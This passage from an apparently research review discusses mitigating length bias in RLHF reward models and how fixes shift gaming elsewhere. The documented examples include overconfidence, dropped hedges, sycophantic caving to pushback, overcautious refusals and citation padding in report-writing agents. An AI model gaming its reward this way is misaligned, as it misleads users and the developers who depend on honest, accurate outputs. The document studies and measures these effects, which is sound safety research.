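Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, in which the pressure moved from length to confidence. But most of the damage was a loss of accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 at λ = 8. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. If confidence had stayed at 80%, the same loss of accuracy would count as an overcorrection in their table.

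The size of the loss is also uncertain. Each policy answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so a range as wide as 29% to 52% means the four runs at λ = 8 differed greatly from one another.

The cause of the drop in accuracy is also unclear. The TriviaQA prompt asks for a short answer and a probability, which leaves little text to cut. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the penalized policies refused to answer more often, though they consider it unlikely. They also didn't directly test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the shift. The penalty could instead have trained the policy to drop hedges simply because they add tokens. To separate these explanations, they suggest measuring how the reward changes with confidence among equally long answers to the same prompt. If the reward model is responsible, a developer could correct its bias against hedging,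 while a direct effect of the penalty would call for a weaker or differently shaped penalty.

Flattery, the other feature they tracked, did not change significantly. They measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The starting model did so 65% of the time, and the trained policies did so between 58% and 65% of the time, with no consistent trend.

Miao and colleagues found a different side effect in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), when they retested a length penalty on three chat models with another reward model. The policies' win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining gaming took the form of overcautious refusals. Such refusals are almost the opposite of overconfidence, which suggests that the side effect of a length penalty depends on the reward model and the policy. But Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through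 examples and did not compare them with the responses of an unpenalized policy.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a policy with separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, a setup closer to the combined rewards of report-writing agents. With more weight on relevance, the answers became shorter and their accuracy and completeness scores fell. This may be an ordinary trade-off between competing goals, since all three scores remained in the reward. The study also measured these changes with the same reward models it used for training.

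None of these experiments involved an agent that searches and writes a long report. Access to sources might prevent some of the accuracy loss. A rubric judge may also penalize hedging less than Skywork-Llama-8B does, especially if the rubric has a criterion for stating uncertainty. But a report has many more places where a missing caveat can mislead the reader.

### Why a fixed test set can't separate the outcomes

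Developers often test a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, measuring how often it ranks the better answer first or whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measure can reliably distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even when the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

The proof uses a simple example in which the reward gives equal credit for length, for another gameable feature and for true quality. The correction removes the credit for length. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, and β is the strength of that penalty. Under these assumptions, every other feature changes by

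change in a feature = −(covariance between length and the feature) ÷ β

The covariance across the starting model's answers is positive if longer answers tend to have more of the feature, and negative if they tend to have less. The same formula applies to true quality.

Here are four possible starting models, with invented numbers and β = 1. The other gameable feature is confidence.

| Longer answers by the starting model are | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
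|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| Worse and less confident | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| Better and less confident | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| Better | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward gives confidence the same weight before and after the correction. Confidence rises in the middle two rows because training no longer favours long answers, which contain more hedging in those models.

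Suppose the developer tests the reward on answers that other models wrote. Those answers, their quality and their scores are the same whichever starting model the developer plans to train, so every statistic from the test set is identical in all four rows, although the outcomes differ. Adding more test answers or features doesn't help, because the test set still wouldn't show how the policy itself writes.

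In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show that a reward model can look neutral on a test set and still change a policy's style. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a reward model's training data, then tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in one of these formats. It scored the version with a list higher 51.0% of the time and the version with bold text higher 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They used this reward model to select the best and worst of a Llama model's answers and trained the Llama model on those pairs. It then used both lists and bold text more often than before. Perhaps its formatted answers also had other features that the reward model scored highly.

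An important exception to the theorem is that, when the test set consists of the starting model's own answers, a developer who knows β can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the starting model almost never wrote, and new forms of gaming are likely to appear in those answers.

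A fixed test can help weed out poor reward models, even though it can't show what a particular correction did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of error in their data and optimized policies against them. The reward models' accuracy on a fixed test had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-*n* selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

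A second theorem shows that the developer can determine the outcome by measuring the change in true quality and the drift of every other gameable feature between the two trained policies. The proof is short because the table defines each outcome by exactly those measurements. The main difficulty is obtaining them, particularly for true quality. Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA accuracy to represent true quality in their experiment. If they had used MMLU accuracy instead, they would have found neutral substitution in the same policies.

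Rankings also don't reflect the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but the reward becomes weaker relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this change when the reward has only one part but not when it combines several. If a length correction shrinks the differences between rubric scores, the citation and format scores gain influence even though their weights haven't changed.

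### What 30 published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to meet their standard for a successful mitigation.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but the work didn't measure enough other features | 12 |
| The work didn't isolate or measure the effect on a trained policy's quality | 13 |

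The evidence of a decline for two of the five works in the first row comes from Lamparth and colleagues' retest of calibration and mechanistic reward shaping. Another of the five, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested an existing method that balances long and short answers in the training data. A GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 45%. The corrected policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. The study didn't track other features, so this could be either overcorrection or substitution.

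The survey doesn't show that the 12 works in the second row failed. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) trained a small extra network to absorb the length bias and discarded it before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the corrected policy in about 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter in every set-up. These results are good evidence of an improvement, but they can't establish whether the policy also changed in other ways, such as becoming more confident or more flattering.

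*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) measured one such side effect, refusals of harmless requests. Its corrected reward model raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%. When the researchers used it to choose among sampled answers, these refusals rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The improvement came with little visible side effect, but the study tracked only length and refusals.

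Corrections that researchers test only on the reward model often have mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues examined the FsfairX reward model and OffsetBias, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce several biases. These are the shares of pairs in which each model chose the version with a given feature:

| Feature | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
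| List | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Link | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

Four preferences moved closer to the neutral 50%, while the preferences on lists and affirmative tone moved further away. The fine-tuning didn't target formatting, so these shifts are side effects. They would look like substitution or success depending on whether someone looked only at lists or only at bold text.

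In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to correct a reward model's bias towards elaborate style by reweighting its training examples. They estimated how each example affected the model's errors on different parts of RM-Bench, then retrained the model with the new example weights. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed.

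The correction also made accuracy collapse on safety questions that a model should answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular example, Wang and colleagues could trace most of the collapse to a small group of examples and confirm this by removing them. They then fixed the problem by setting separate targets for each subject. Overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but the loss on RewardBench 2, a different test, grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. These results concern the reward model's choices on fixed test sets, so they don't show how a policy trained against it would behave.

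### Features to track in report-writing agents

To apply this test to a report-writing agent, a developer would train two copies from the same starting point, one with the countermeasure and one without, and have both write reports on the same new questions. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu's citation reward this way, but they compared benchmark scores, which don't show whether the agent hedged less or copied more.

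The last column of this table shows whether researchers have measured each feature in report-writing agents or only in other models. It marks a feature as conjectured if the concern rests on reasoning or isolated examples.

| Feature | Countermeasure that might change it | What to measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Length penalty | Share of uncertain claims that the report presents as uncertain | Other models: stated confidence rose under a length penalty |
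| Claims per page | Length penalty, rubric or support check | Separate factual claims per 500 words | Other models: claims per answer rose with rubric scores |
| Copied text | Support check | Share of the report that matches its sources word for word | Conjectured |
| Trivial claims | Support check | Share of claims that a reader considers not worth stating | Conjectured from isolated examples |
| Citations per claim | Existence check or citation reward | Average number of sources for each cited claim | Report-writing agents: citations per report, but not the effect of a countermeasure |
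| Source quality | Existence check or citation store | Share of citations to reliable sources | Report-writing agents: ratings of finished reports only |
| Uncited claims | Support check that skips them | Share of factual claims without a traceable source | Report-writing agents: 37.5% of checkable claims in DEER lacked their own citation |

Lumer and colleagues' report-writing agent also hedged less in some cases after they optimized its prompts, but they describe individual cases, not a rate.

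Citations deserve attention even when a countermeasure targets only length. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a link in 87% of otherwise identical pairs. If a judge with this preference no longer rewards padding, adding links may become one of the easiest ways left to raise the score. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so a developer would need to repeat the test with the current judge.

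The developer also has to decide which features count as gaming. Two citations for a disputed claim may be better than one, and fewer hedges improve a report if the evidence is strong. That is why the suggested measure in the table is hedging on uncertain claims rather than a count of words such as "may". A weakness of Lamparth and colleagues' classification is that it also depends on such a decision, since they chose to treat expressed confidence as irrelevant to quality.

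To measure true quality, they recommend a judge that doesn't share the training reward's instructions. This matters because Mahmoud and colleagues' judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the untrained model when they didn't. For reports, experts could compare the two versions without knowing which agent wrote them, and check a sample of claims against the sources.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest best-of-*n* selection as an alternative that takes less compute than training two agents several times each. The starting agent could write 16 reports on each question, and the developer could compare the report that the original reward scores highest with the one that the corrected reward scores highest. If the corrected reward favors reports that are shorter but also hedge less, the developer has an early warning. This method only tests reports that the agent already writes,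 so it may miss gaming that appears later in training. The developer should also repeat the test with a different starting agent, because the theorem shows that the same correction can help one model and harm another.

Some features will change by chance. If a developer tracks seven independent features and tests each at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Lamparth and colleagues therefore allow a margin for noise before counting a feature as changed. The margin has to reflect differences between training runs, which were large in their experiment. A wide margin reduces false alarms but can hide a small shift that affects every report.

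Even a perfect result on all seven features would only rule out substitution among those seven. An agent could still start to favour sources behind paywalls, for example. A developer can look for such changes by comparing reports from early and late in training without a list of suspected faults, using either human readers or a detector like the one Wang, Hao and colleagues built. The developer can then add any new pattern to the list for the next comparison.
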